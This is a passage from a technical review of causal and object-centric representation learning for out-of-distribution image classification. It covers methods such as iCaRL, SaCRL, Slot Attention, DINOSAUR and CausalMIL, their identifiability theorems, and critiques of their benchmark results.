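The third phase trains a classifier on the direct causes alone. Once the causes are known, IRM's two-level problem splits into two separate problems. The second is ordinary training with the causes as input, so it needs no penalty or penalty weight λ.

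The guarantee requires that the latents produce the image in the same way in every environment, and that the direct causes determine the label's distribution in the same way. A new camera with a blue tint violates the first condition unless the tint is one of the latents. Lu and colleagues relax the second condition slightly by allowing the label to be noisier in some environments, as long as its average given the causes stays the same. They also assume that no unobserved variable influences two or more of the latents, the label, the image and the environment. In 2021 they reported that iCaRL outperformed various earlier methods on synthetic and real datasets.

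### Models with the split built in

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, avoid the search for causes by dividing the latents in advance. One block, z_c, produces the label. The other, z_s, affects only the image. In environment e, the joint distribution is

pᵉ(x, y, z_c, z_s) = p(x | z_c, z_s) · p(y | z_c) · pᵉ(z_c, z_s)

Only the last factor is indexed by environment. The image and label mechanisms are shared across environments, so a distribution shift is a change in how causal and spurious latents occur together. In an example from Sun and colleagues, one photographer goes out on sunny mornings and mostly finds dogs on grass, while another goes out on snowy evenings and mostly finds cats on snow. The time and weather are a hidden common cause of the animal and the scenery, and each photographer's habits produce a different association between animal and scenery.

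Sun and colleagues' model allows different causal relations from iCaRL. It permits a hidden common cause of z_c and z_s, but the label affects neither block. The image and the label also have no direct effect on each other, as when a clinician records a patient's disease status while performing an ultrasound scan.

z_c affects both the image and the label, while z_s affects only the image, so the two blocks can be separated. Under their assumptions, Sun and colleagues prove that the learned z_c contains no information from z_s and matches the true z_c up to reordering and a separate transformation of each variable. As with IRM, the environments must differ enough in how z_c and z_s are associated.

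To classify a new image, the method searches for latent values that would produce it under the shared image mechanism, then applies p(y | z_c). The search should not reuse the association between object and background learned in training. Suppose a bird stands half hidden in bamboo, and the visible pixels are four times as likely if it is a waterbird. If only 5% of birds in bamboo were waterbirds in training, Bayes' rule with that association gives a 17% probability that this bird is one. If the method instead treats waterbirds and other birds as equally common, the probability is 80%. The association matters much less when the view is clear. If the pixels are 10,000 times as likely for a waterbird, the probability is 99.8% even with the training association.

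Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, use the same factorisation in their Causal Semantic Generative model but train on a single environment, so they cannot observe the association between the two blocks changing. One version of their method replaces that association at test time with a distribution in which the blocks are independent, which gives the 80% answer in the example. They prove that fitting one environment can identify the causal block under certain conditions, and they reported better out-of-distribution accuracy than the usual methods of the time. Sun and colleagues had reported similar gains in 2020 on tasks with confounding and selection bias and on a healthcare task.

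### What the guarantees require

| Method | Training environments | Relation between latents and image |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | Several, with an index for each image | Shared and one-to-one, apart from noise |
| Latent Causal Invariant Model | Several, with an index for each image and varied associations | Shared and one-to-one, apart from noise |
| Causal Semantic Generative model | One | Shared and one-to-one, apart from noise |

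Recovering the factors can require many environments. The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues, on which iCaRL builds, requires at least nk + 1 sufficiently different values of the extra variable, where n is the number of latents and k is the number of parameters that shape each latent's distribution. For ten normally distributed latents whose means and variances both change, that is 21 values. Each environment supplies one value per label, so a task with two labels needs at least 11 environments. iCaRL's richer prior has more parameters, which would raise the number, while a continuous label would supply many more values per environment.

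The one-to-one condition requires different latent values to produce different images. It fails when reeds hide a bird's feet, because the same pixels are consistent with both webbed and unwebbed feet. It also fails when a scene contains several interchangeable objects, since swapping the variables of two identical gulls leaves the image unchanged.

### Why invariance alone does not identify the latents

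The assumptions about the latents' distribution would be unnecessary if stable prediction across environments were enough to recover the latents. Bing and colleagues prove that it is not, even under very favourable conditions. Their learner has unlimited data and infinitely many environments, in which an intervention can set all the latents to any chosen values. The label Y follows f_causal(Z) plus noise, and the image is X = g_causal(Z), where no two latent vectors produce the same image. The learner looks for the functions f and g with the smallest worst-case error:

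minimise over f and g: max over environments of E[(Y − f(g⁻¹(X)))²]

If the learner could observe the latents directly, this objective would identify f_causal. If a function f differs from f_causal at some setting a of the latents, then in the environment that sets the latents to a, its error exceeds the unavoidable noise by the squared difference between the two functions at a. f_causal is therefore the only function with no excess error in any environment.

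When the latents are hidden, the same argument identifies only the complete mapping from image to label. For any invertible function Ψ,

f_causal ∘ g_causal⁻¹ = (f_causal ∘ Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ ∘ g_causal⁻¹)

Different latents with a different predictor can give the same answer for every image. Suppose a bird's score is Y = b + 2w + noise, where b is its bill length and w is the extent of its webbing. A learner could instead use the variables u = b + 2w and v = w³, and predict Y = u. This loses no information, because b and w can be computed from u and v. The predictions are also correct under every intervention on b and w, even though u mixes two separate parts of the bird.

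Requiring a linear label mechanism does not solve the problem, because the predictor Y = u is linear. Bing and colleagues prove that this requirement constrains Ψ in only one of its d dimensions, where d is the number of latents. Ψ can distort the others arbitrarily as long as it remains invertible.

One fix is to use more labels. Suppose a second score equals b − w and the learner must predict both scores with linear functions of its learned variables. Those variables must then be linear combinations of b and w, which rules out w³. Bing and colleagues cite a theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues showing that the latents can be fully identified when there are at least as many label dimensions as latents. The theorem doesn't use invariance. Waterbirds images vary in many ways, but the dataset has only one label.

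For future work, they propose a different fix, in which the image process and the label mechanism are both linear and a sparsity constraint limits how many variables interact. They do not prove that this works, and they note that linearity alone would not be enough. Assuming linearity would also help in practice, because real environments are finite in number and cover a limited range of latent values, and an unrestricted non-linear function can take any values outside that range.

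iCaRL and the Latent Causal Invariant Model are consistent with these impossibility results because they fit the distribution of the images as well as predicting the label. Their assumptions about how the latents' distribution varies are what rule out mixtures such as u. Those assumptions are difficult to check, since no one observes the latents. High accuracy in a new environment doesn't confirm them either, because u predicts the label just as well as b and w do.

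### Few environments and finite samples

More recent theory reduces the number of environments by using interventions that change several latents at once. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, study a linear model with no noise in the observations:

X = BZ, Z = AᵀZ + ν

The matrix B turns the d latents into a much larger number p of measurements. The non-zero entries of A show which latents influence which, and ν contains independent noise terms. In each experimental environment, an intervention switches off an unknown set of latents by removing their causes and their noise. For every pair of latents, some environment must switch off the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse.

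Four such environments are enough to distinguish six latents, because there are six ways to choose two environments out of four and each latent can be switched off in a different pair. For example, a latent that is off in environments 1 and 2 is the only one active in both 3 and 4. By the same argument, nine environments are enough for 100 latents. With interventions on single latents, the number of environments needed would grow in proportion to the number of latents. Lee and colleagues prove that on the order of log d environments suffice for d latents. This matches a known lower bound that holds even when the latents are observed and the interventions' targets are known.

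Their method recovers the model in three steps:

1. It compares the spaces spanned by the measurements in different environments. A latent that has been switched off contributes nothing to that environment's space, so the dimensions shared by different sets of environments reveal which latents were switched off where.
2. It recovers each column of B by intersecting the spaces of all environments in which the corresponding latent is active. In the example, the spaces from environments 3 and 4 share a single direction. With B known, the latents follow from the measurements.
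3. It uses data without interventions, collected under two noise levels, to find the causal graph. The ratio between the two noise levels must be different for every latent.

The proof also covers finite samples. If r is the largest number of latents active in any environment and n is the sample size, the typical error in a column of B shrinks in proportion to √(r·log(pn)/n). Ignoring the logarithm, four times as much data halves the error. The only earlier error bound that Lee and colleagues know of, for interventions on single latents, shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. Recovering the exact graph also requires every non-zero effect in A to exceed a threshold proportional to √(d²·log(pn)/n). The constants in these rates are unspecified, so the rates do not give the sample size needed for a particular dataset.

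The result is difficult to apply to photographs. Averaging two pictures of a gull in different positions gives two faint gulls, not one gull halfway between them, so pixel values are not a linear function of position. Environments that completely switch off chosen latents are also rare outside experiments. Lee and colleagues mention gene-editing studies that disturb several genes at once as a practical case. Their theory includes no label, so a user would still have to find out which recovered latents cause the label.

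### When the right invariance is unknown

All these methods assume a causal structure in advance. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer part of it from the data. Their method, SaCRL, does not recover individual latents. It learns a representation φ(X) of the image and chooses among three conditions that the representation might satisfy:

| Assumed structure | Condition on the representation |
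|---|---|
| The label causes the features | φ(X) is independent of the environment, given the label |
| The features cause the label, and a hidden variable affects the features | The label is independent of the environment, given φ(X) |
| The features cause the label, and a hidden variable affects the label and other features | φ(X) is independent of the environment |

IRM aims for the second condition. The choice between the two can matter because, when the share of waterbirds changes, the webbed-feet detector from the Bayes' rule example satisfies only the first.

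For each condition, SaCRL calculates a violation V_k from a measure of statistical dependence that is zero when two variables are independent. For the two conditions that contain the word "given", it first subtracts what the given variable predicts. It then minimises

worst-case training error + λ · SoftMin(V₁, V₂, V₃)

In the experiments, the first term was the average error over the worse half of the environments. SoftMin is a smooth version of the minimum, so the penalty depends mostly on whichever condition is easiest to satisfy. A condition's weight is proportional to exp(−βV_k), and β increases during training. With violations of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, the weights are 0.37, 0.34 and 0.28 at β = 1, but 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero at β = 50. This gradual selection helped on one synthetic dataset, where the full method identified the right structure in 89.0% of runs, compared with 79.5% when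 Behnam and Wang made it commit to the smallest violation from the start.

In the theory, an accurate representation can satisfy the true structure's condition, but every accurate representation violates the other two by at least some gap η. With n samples per environment and the dependence measure scaled in the usual way, the probability of choosing the wrong structure is at most 6·exp(−nη²/2048). For a gap of 0.1, this bound guarantees a 95% chance of choosing the correct structure only with about 980,000 samples per environment. The proof for the first two conditions also assumes that the noise left after the subtraction is independent of the given variable. A binary label violates this assumption whenever its probability varies with the image.

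The method needed far less data in simulations. With three environments and 2,000 samples in total, it identified each of the three structures in at least 89% of runs, and with 5,000 samples in at least 95%. Behnam and Wang also built five tests from published causal networks, and the method was right in 75% to 95% of the 20 runs on each test. None of the five had a label that causes all the features. The authors say they kept only tests in which the wrong condition's violation was more than 5 standard deviations above chance, but they list the weakest at 4.2.

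The image experiments compared SaCRL with ERM, IRM and two other methods. Three of the datasets come from DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks in which models train on several domains and are tested on another. These are the average accuracies on the held-out domains, with the Colored MNIST results for comparison:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 27.2% | 21.3% | 45.2% |
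| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome (four styles of everyday objects) | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

There are several reasons to be cautious about these gains. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight λ by accuracy on the test domain, which a real user could not do. For the three DomainBed datasets, they kept the pretrained image network fixed. When they trained the whole network on PACS with photographs held out, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They did not compare SaCRL with iCaRL or the other latent-variable models.

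The Colored MNIST score is the best in the comparison, but it is worse than guessing between two labels and below the 66.9% that IRM reached in its original experiment. The dataset does not support Behnam and Wang's explanation for IRM's low score. They argue that IRM enforces the wrong condition because the label causes the colour, but shape and label have the same joint distribution in every environment, so shape satisfies all three conditions, including IRM's.

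Colour alone is also practically independent of the environment, as the third condition requires. The two labels are about equally common, so about half the images are red in every environment, however often colour agrees with the label. A penalty on the smallest violation therefore does little to favour shape over colour. The theory excludes such coincidences by assuming that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph, but balanced classes are common in benchmarks.

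On PACS, SaCRL selected the first structure when paintings or sketches were held out, and the second when photographs or cartoons were held out. Its statistical test rejected all three conditions in every case, so Behnam and Wang describe each selected structure as the closest one rather than as identified.

They also tested SaCRL on data in which features and label influence each other, which fits none of the three structures. With equal influence in both directions, SaCRL reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for ERM and 66.5% for the best other method. The first two structures received almost equal weights of 0.42, which suggests that neither fit the data better than the other. However, the test for detecting that no structure fits gave a p-value of 0.18 in a separate set of runs, so it missed the mismatch at the usual 0.05 threshold. It did detect the mismatch when the influence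 was slightly unequal.

As Behnam and Wang made the environments more alike, the method's advantage over ERM fell from 12.7 to 7.0 points. On one synthetic dataset, the method identified the right structure in 71.5% of runs with two environments, 89.0% with three and 96.5% with four, so they recommend at least three. Colored MNIST provides only two for training.

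## How do object-level methods represent a scene, and what does theory say they gain?

The scene-level methods that try to recover latent factors store them in one vector with a fixed order, so their guarantees do not cover scenes with interchangeable objects. An object-level method stores the scene as a set of slots whose order has no meaning. In theory, under certain conditions, a model that uses this format can find the objects without labels or multiple environments, and it can then recover each object's properties from fewer kinds of examples. Neither result guarantees that the model can identify which objects or properties determine the label.

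### Slot Attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method on which many later models build. An encoder, such as a convolutional network, first turns the image into N feature vectors x₁ to x_N, each tied to a position in the image. Slot Attention then turns these into K slots, s₁ to s_K:

1. It draws K starting slots at random from a single normal distribution, whose mean and spread it learns in training.
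2. It scores every pairing of a feature vector with a slot: Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ)·q(sⱼ)/√D. Here k and q are learned linear maps into a common space with D dimensions.
3. It divides each feature vector among the slots: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where the sum runs over the slots.
4. It computes a weighted mean for each slot: uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ·v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, where v is a third learned linear map.
5. It updates each slot: sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ). The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a small network that combines the old slot with the new mean. Another small network can then refine the result.

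The method repeats steps 2 to 5, and Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.

Step 3 makes the slots compete for each patch. The shares of a patch's feature vector add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can take more of the patch only if the others take less. If each slot's shares added up to 1 across the patches instead, every slot could concentrate on the gull, leaving none to represent the bamboo behind it.

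Suppose an image has only three patches, and the first round of scoring gives these values:

| Patch | Score, slot A | Score, slot B | Share, slot A | Share, slot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull, breast | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Gull, wing | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Bamboo | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Let v be brightness, which is 1 for the gull and 0 for the bamboo. The weighted mean is then 0.93 for slot A and 0.31 for slot B. Slot B is still a mixture, but the next round starts from two slots that differ more clearly, so the shares tend to become more one-sided. Locatello and colleagues saw this in their images, where slots covered parts of several objects after the first round and specialised in single objects by the second. The procedure resembles soft k-means clustering, with the slots as cluster centres and a learned measure of similarity.

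All slots use the same learned maps, and their starting values are drawn from the same distribution, so no slot is reserved for gulls or for the left side of the image. Shuffling the starting slots shuffles the final ones in the same way. A user can also change the number of slots after training.

To train the model without labels, Locatello and colleagues added a decoder that turns each slot separately into a full-size picture x̂ⱼ and a mask mⱼ. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the reconstruction is

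x̂ = Σⱼ mⱼ · x̂ⱼ

Training minimises the squared difference between x̂ and the original image. This can lead slots to represent individual objects, even though the objective has no explicit term for objects, because a slot has limited capacity and one object with a consistent colour and shape is easier to encode than fragments of several.

Slot Attention worked well on simple synthetic scenes. Locatello and colleagues compared its masks with the true outlines, excluding background pixels, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0% for a random grouping and 100% for a perfect one. Their baseline replaced Slot Attention with an ordinary network that fills the slots in a fixed order.

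| Dataset | Slot Attention | Fixed-order network |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR6 (up to six rendered solids) | 98.8% | 60.4% |
| Multi-dSprites (up to five flat shapes) | 91.3% | 60.3% |
| Tetrominoes (three block shapes) | 99.5% | 25.1% |

The Tetrominoes score omits one of five runs, in which the model split the image into stripes. Colour made some of these scenes easier. The model scored only 69.4% on Multi-dSprites with white shapes on a black background, but it still scored 98.5% on a greyscale version of CLEVR6.

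The scores also don't show what happens to the background. Slot Attention usually spread a uniform background over all the slots instead of giving it its own slot. Locatello and colleagues regard this as harmless for separating and reconstructing objects, but it would matter more to a user who wants to discard the background, because the gull's slot might still contain some of it. Locatello and colleagues also expected the model to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures, which most photographs have.

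### From pixels to pretrained features

Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2023) confirmed that expectation in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*. They tested Slot Attention on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, two synthetic datasets with realistic scanned objects on detailed backgrounds. Slot Attention did about as well as a baseline that divides every image into the same regular blocks. A larger network did not close the gap to real photographs.

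Their explanation is that early in training, a model can quickly reduce its pixel reconstruction error by matching colour statistics, which helps it find objects only if each has a distinct colour. A gull's grey wing, for example, may be closer in colour to the water than to the bird's white breast.

Their method, DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention and changes the target of the reconstruction. It uses DINO, a vision transformer trained on the ImageNet photographs without labels, to compute a feature vector for each image patch. If h holds these vectors and y is the decoder's output, the loss is

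L = ‖y − h‖²

DINO's features vary little within an object, even where its colours vary. One slot can therefore reconstruct the bird's breast and wing together more easily than the wing and the water. Three other self-supervised networks also worked reasonably well as reconstruction targets, so the gain does not depend on DINO.

In most of the experiments, the same fixed DINO network supplied both the features that Slot Attention groups and the targets that the decoder reconstructs. Seitzer and colleagues tried two decoders. One reconstructs the features from each slot separately and blends the results with masks, as in the original method. The other is a transformer that generates the features one patch at a time from all the slots together. They used the transformer for photographs but recommend starting with the simpler decoder on a new dataset, because the transformer takes more effort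 to tune.

DINOSAUR clearly outperformed earlier object-level models on the synthetic data, and the DINOSAUR paper describes it as the first unsupervised object-level model to scale to photograph collections such as COCO. However, much of the grouping was already present in the pretrained features. Simple k-means clustering of those features beat the older slot models on MOVi. The objects DINOSAUR finds therefore depend on the similarities DINO learned from ImageNet, and its masks are only as fine as the patches.

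Later models have changed other parts of the design. *QASA* (2026) lists several new decoders, including some that reconstruct the image by diffusion. Seitzer and colleagues found that training the pretrained encoder further produced slots that did not focus on objects, and later models generally kept it fixed. *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning* presents a training recipe that avoids this problem and reports better object discovery on COCO. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still lists the fixed encoder as one of the two main limits of slot models. The other is too little high-level information about what the objects are, which makes the models overly sensitive to low-level features.

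### When can a model provably separate the objects?

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a model is certain to separate the objects in an image. It writes an image as x = f(z₁, …, z_K), where the latent vector z_k holds the M properties of object k. The function f is smooth and invertible, and must meet two further conditions.

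The first is compositionality, which requires each pixel to depend on at most one object. Let I_k(z) be the set of pixels that change when the properties of object k change slightly. For any two different objects k and j, I_k(z) and I_j(z) must share no pixels. These sets may differ from image to image because objects move.

Compositionality alone would allow one latent vector to describe a gull and a boat together. Irreducibility rules this out by requiring that no object split into independent parts. For a set of pixels S, let J_S be the matrix of derivatives of those pixels with respect to the latents. Its rank counts the independent ways in which small changes to the latents can alter S. For every division of an object's pixels into two parts S₁ and S₂, irreducibility requires

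rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) < rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂)

If a gull has two properties, horizontal position and brightness, both affect its front half and its back half, so each half has rank 2. The whole gull also has rank 2, which is less than 2 + 2, so the halves belong to the same object. If a latent vector instead holds one position for a gull and another for a boat, the gull's pixels have rank 1, the boat's have rank 1, and together they have rank 2. Since 2 = 1 + 1, they count as two objects. A flapping wing still belongs to the gull because the wing and the body share a position.

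The theorem concerns a model that encodes images into slots and reconstructs them from the slots without loss. If each pixel of the decoder's output also depends on at most one slot, then every learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one object's properties. The learned slots may come in a different order from the true ones. Identifiability holds only for whole objects, since a learned slot may mix the gull's position with its brightness.

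The proof works by counting dimensions. Suppose the gull and the boat have two properties each, and the model has two slots with two numbers each. If one slot drew half the gull and half the boat, it would need four numbers but has only two. Storing some of this information in the other slot would make some pixels depend on both slots, which violates compositionality.

This guarantee requires much less data than those of iCaRL and related scene-level methods, and it needs no labels, environments or interventions. The objects can be statistically dependent, as long as every combination of latent values is possible. In an example from Brady and colleagues, the presence of a coffee cup makes a table more likely, but the two are separate objects that a definition based on correlation would tend to merge.

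Real photographs break the conditions in several ways. A pixel that shows a gull reflected in water depends on both the gull and the water, and translucent objects cause the same problem. Where one object covers another, the pixels along the edge also depend on both. A change of lighting affects every object at once, so the light does not fit into any one slot. Practical decoders also break the conditions, because swapping two latent vectors leaves the image unchanged, which makes f non-invertible. Brady and colleagues expect that they can adapt the theorem to this last case, but they leave the proof for later work.

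Practical models depart from the theory as well. Slot Attention's decoder blends the slots with masks, so every slot can affect every pixel. Brady and colleagues measure such overlap with a quantity they call compositional contrast:

C = Σₙ Σ_{k<j} ‖∂fₙ/∂z_k‖ · ‖∂fₙ/∂z_j‖

Here n runs over the pixels, and the sum is zero only if no pixel depends on more than one slot. They prove that a model with zero reconstruction error and zero contrast separates the objects if the images meet the two conditions and the slots are the right size. Of 180 models trained on artificial data that met the conditions, those with low reconstruction error and low contrast recovered the true objects well.

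They then trained Slot Attention and two other object-level models on pictures of two to four simple shapes, without penalising the contrast. Slots again matched objects better when both quantities were lower. But each slot had 16 numbers for an object with only five properties, and the theorem requires these two counts to be equal. The models used the spare capacity to store information about other objects, although the decoder presumably ignored that information. A mask that covers only the gull therefore doesn't prove that the gull's slot describes only the gull, and a classifier that reads the slot could still use information about the forest.

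### Why two identical objects defeat a fixed-order vector

*Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) starts from the lack of invertibility that Brady and colleagues set aside. Its example is a picture of coloured balls, two of which are the same blue. Swapping the two blue balls does not change any pixels. If z lists the properties of all the balls in order and g maps z to the picture, then g(z) = g(Πz), where Π swaps the entries for the two blue balls.

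For two identical balls at horizontal positions 2 and 5, the vectors (2, 5) and (5, 2) give the same image, so no amount of data could show which vector is right. This breaks the one-to-one condition that most theory of causal representation learning relies on.

Every convention for ordering the balls, such as listing the left one first, makes the encoder's output jump suddenly. Suppose the two balls circle each other. After half a turn, they have swapped places and the image is the same as at the start, so the encoder must output the same vector. The entry that described one ball now describes the other, so the encoder must have switched them at some moment, even though the balls moved smoothly. Ordinary neural networks are continuous functions and approximate such jumps poorly.

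The jumps are especially harmful to methods that learn from pairs of images. Mansouri and colleagues build on a method by Ahuja and colleagues that uses an image x and a second image x′ in which one property has changed by an amount δ. It trains an encoder f to minimise

E[(f(x) + δ − f(x′))²]

so that a change in one property moves one latent variable. Suppose the first ball moves from 2 to 3. The encoding should change from (2, 5) to (3, 5), a difference of (1, 0). If the encoder switches the order in between, it gives (5, 3), and the difference becomes (3, −2). The loss then treats one small movement as two large ones in opposite directions.

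### Slot matching and the number of perturbations

Mansouri and colleagues encode the two images as sets of slots and search for the object that changed. They use a variant of Slot Attention that assigns each part of the image more firmly to one slot. A function p reduces each slot to a few latent variables, one per property. If sᵢ are the slots of the first image and s′ⱼ those of the second, the matching term is

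min over i and j: ‖p(s′ⱼ) − (p(sᵢ) + δ)‖²

In the example, the slots give positions 2 and 5 before the change and 5 and 3 after it, with δ = 1. Pairing the first slot before the change with the second slot after it gives an error of (2 + 1 − 3)² = 0, while the other three pairings give 1, 4 and 9. The method picks the pairing with zero error and trains only on that object. It adds the usual reconstruction loss so that the slots still represent the whole image. The experiments used a harder version in which the model was not given δ.

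Mansouri and colleagues also prove that this approach needs fewer perturbations, meaning changes like the movement of the ball. The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues requires perturbations in as many independent directions as there are latent variables. For k objects with d properties each, that is kd kinds of perturbation, while an object-level encoder needs only d. With four objects and five properties, it needs 5 instead of 20. Fewer are enough because the same encoder processes every object, so a change in the size of one ball also shows how size appears in the others.

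The factor of k applies to the number of kinds of perturbation, not the number of images. It assumes that all the objects have the same kinds of properties and that the model has already separated them correctly. For the separation, Mansouri and colleagues rely on Brady's theorem and a related one by Lachapelle and colleagues. The scene-level figure of kd also assumes that the objects can be told apart, for example by colour. If they can't, the scene-level theorem does not apply.

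The experiments measured how closely the recovered variables correlated with the true ones, where a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. These are the scores for images with four flat shapes:

| Model | Position only (2 properties) | Position, colour, size and rotation (5 properties) |
|---|---|---|
| Slots with matching | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Plain network, interchangeable objects | 0.21 | 0.27 |
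| Plain network, distinguishable objects | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Slots trained only to reconstruct | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The plain network is a ResNet-18 that encodes the whole scene as one vector. It does almost as well as the slots once each object has a unique colour or shape, so its failure comes from the objects being interchangeable rather than from a general weakness. Mansouri and colleagues state that its score cannot exceed 1/k with k interchangeable objects. Its scores on position are within that limit, but its scores on five properties are slightly above it, at 0.58, 0.42 and 0.27 for two, three and four objects.

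For the baseline in the last row, Mansouri and colleagues trained a slot model on reconstruction alone and took the main directions in which its slots varied. This baseline did as well as the full method on position, so the perturbations added nothing there, but on five properties they raised the score from 0.84 to 0.94. The baseline probably benefited from the artificial data, in which every property varied independently. Its results come from one training run, compared with three for the full method.

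On rendered three-dimensional shapes, their method scored 0.92 with four objects and five properties. They did not run the plain network on these images. All their scenes had plain backgrounds and at most four objects. The method also requires pairs of images that differ in one property of one object, which photograph collections seldom provide.

Their experiments had no label to predict and no distribution shift, so they measure the recovery of properties, not robustness. The paper lists generalisation under shift as a direction for future work. The argument about interchangeable objects has little bearing on data such as Waterbirds, where a bird and a landscape are easy to tell apart, and matters more for scenes of similar objects, such as a flock of gulls or a shelf of identical boxes.

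### Separating objects is not separating causes

Dittadi wrote in 2022 that separate encodings of objects should in principle support causal inference and human-like generalisation, but that researchers still knew little about how useful such encodings were or how well they generalised. The theorems of Brady and Mansouri leave a gap in that principle, because neither includes a label. A spurious feature can be in any of three places, and even a perfect division into objects deals with them differently:

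| Location of the spurious feature | Example | After perfect separation into slots |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Bamboo behind a gull | In a slot of its own, which the classifier may still use |
| Another object | A fishing boat near a gull | In a slot of its own, which the classifier may still use |
| Property of the labeled object | The colour of a digit | In the same slot as the stable feature |

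In the first two cases, separating the spurious feature makes it easier to remove, but ordinary training on all the slots will not necessarily remove it. In Waterbirds, the water's slot would predict the label just as well as the water's pixels did. The same is true when outlines from a segmentation model replace the slots.

The third case, Colored MNIST, is harder because each image contains a single digit on a plain background, which leaves a slot model almost nothing to separate. The digit's slot contains both shape and colour, and a classifier trained on it with ERM relies more on colour than on shape, just as it does on the whole image. Brady's theorem allows the slot to mix the two properties in any invertible way. The method of Mansouri and colleagues would store colour and shape as separate variables, but a classifier trained on them would still rely more on colour.

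The theorem separates the gull from the water by how each affects the pixels, regardless of how often they occur together. It therefore holds when objects are correlated, but it cannot identify which correlations are spurious. IRM uses changes in correlation between environments to determine what to ignore. An object-level method also needs evidence about what to ignore, whether from environments, interventions or a user who knows which object matters.

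Keeping only one slot can also discard a real cause of the label. The label "bird on a boat", for example, depends on both objects and their relative position, so a classifier that receives only the bird's slot lacks some of the information it needs.

### A causal split within each instance

*Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the missing split inside each part of an image. Its method, CausalMIL, belongs to multi-instance learning, in which the training data are groups of instances called bags. A bag might be a photograph of tissue, and its instances the patches around individual cells. The training data include a label for each bag but not for its instances. A bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance, such as a patch showing a cancerous cell, and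 negative otherwise.

CausalMIL divides the latent variables of each instance into two blocks, z_c and z_e. z_c holds the causes of the instance's label, such as the form of a cell. z_e holds features that the instance may inherit from its bag, such as the strength of the stain on that slide. The relation between z_c and the label is the same in every bag, but that between z_e and the label may change, so each bag serves as an environment.

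This analogy gives the method far more environments than most datasets offer. Like iCaRL, it uses an identifiable variational autoencoder, but it conditions the prior on a summary of the bag, which a network computes by transforming each instance and summing the results. If the prior has k parameters, the theorem requires k + 1 sufficiently different bags. A hundred tissue images provide a hundred bags, whereas Colored MNIST has only two training environments.

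The theorem identifies the latent variables but does not sort them into z_c and z_e. For that, CausalMIL relies on its training procedure:

1. A linear classifier estimates from the latents how likely each instance in a bag is to be positive.
2. The method selects the instance with the highest estimate.
3. It trains the model to reconstruct that instance and predict the bag's label from it, while keeping its latents close to the bag's prior.

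Zhang and colleagues argue that a linear classifier can't rely on the strength of the stain, because the stain differs from bag to bag. They add that storing the stain would benefit the encoder little, because it reconstructs only one instance per bag. This argument is plausible but isn't a proof, and it would fail if the stain were stronger on most slides that contain cancer.

CausalMIL was tested on finding positive instances in 100 images of colon tissue with 22,444 patches. The positive instances were epithelial cells, which line the surface of the organ. CausalMIL's F-score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, was 0.833, compared with 0.675 for the best earlier method.

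Zhang and colleagues also tested CausalMIL under distribution shift on Colored MNIST. They grouped the training digits into bags and gave CausalMIL only the bag labels, while the other methods had a label for every image. They report a test accuracy of 89.2% for CausalMIL, compared with 68.8% for iCaRL, 62.8% for IRM and 10.5% for ERM.

The margin is probably much smaller than it looks. Because of the dataset's flipped labels, a classifier based on shape alone can't exceed 75% accuracy. CausalMIL's training accuracy of 91.9% is also above the 85% limit for any rule based on shape and colour on those labels. Most likely, its scores were measured against the correct labels, while most of the other scores come from the iCaRL paper and were measured against the flipped ones. If iCaRL's mistakes were unrelated to the flips, a score of 68.8% on flipped labels would correspond to about 88% on correct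 ones, nearly the same as CausalMIL's.

Colour also does not meet the model's definition of a bag-inherited feature, because each digit's colour depends on its own label rather than its bag. Colour usually matches the label throughout the training data, so the argument that a linear classifier must ignore features that vary between bags does not explain why CausalMIL would ignore colour.

CausalMIL does not find objects either. Its input is already divided into instances, which are patches around marked cells or images of single digits. Applying it to photographs of birds would first require slots or outlines to serve as instances. The light in the scene would then be a bag-inherited feature, while the ocean would be a separate instance. Using photographs of landbirds over water as negative bags would teach the model that the ocean is not a waterbird. But the rule that one positive instance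 makes a bag positive would still exclude labels such as "bird on a boat", and Zhang and colleagues leave other rules to future work.

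## Do scene-level invariance methods beat ordinary training?

On standard benchmarks, scene-level invariance methods usually do no better than ordinary training. They can do better on datasets where a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses at test time, but often only when experimenters tune the methods on test data. Researchers disagree about how much these results are due to the benchmarks rather than the methods.

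### The DomainBed comparison

Early papers on new methods used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so their results were hard to compare. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested nine methods using the same procedure, which they released as the DomainBed software. The nine are ERM, IRM, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), four methods that match the distribution of features across domains, one that trains on blends of images from different domains, and one that simulates the shift to a new domain during training.

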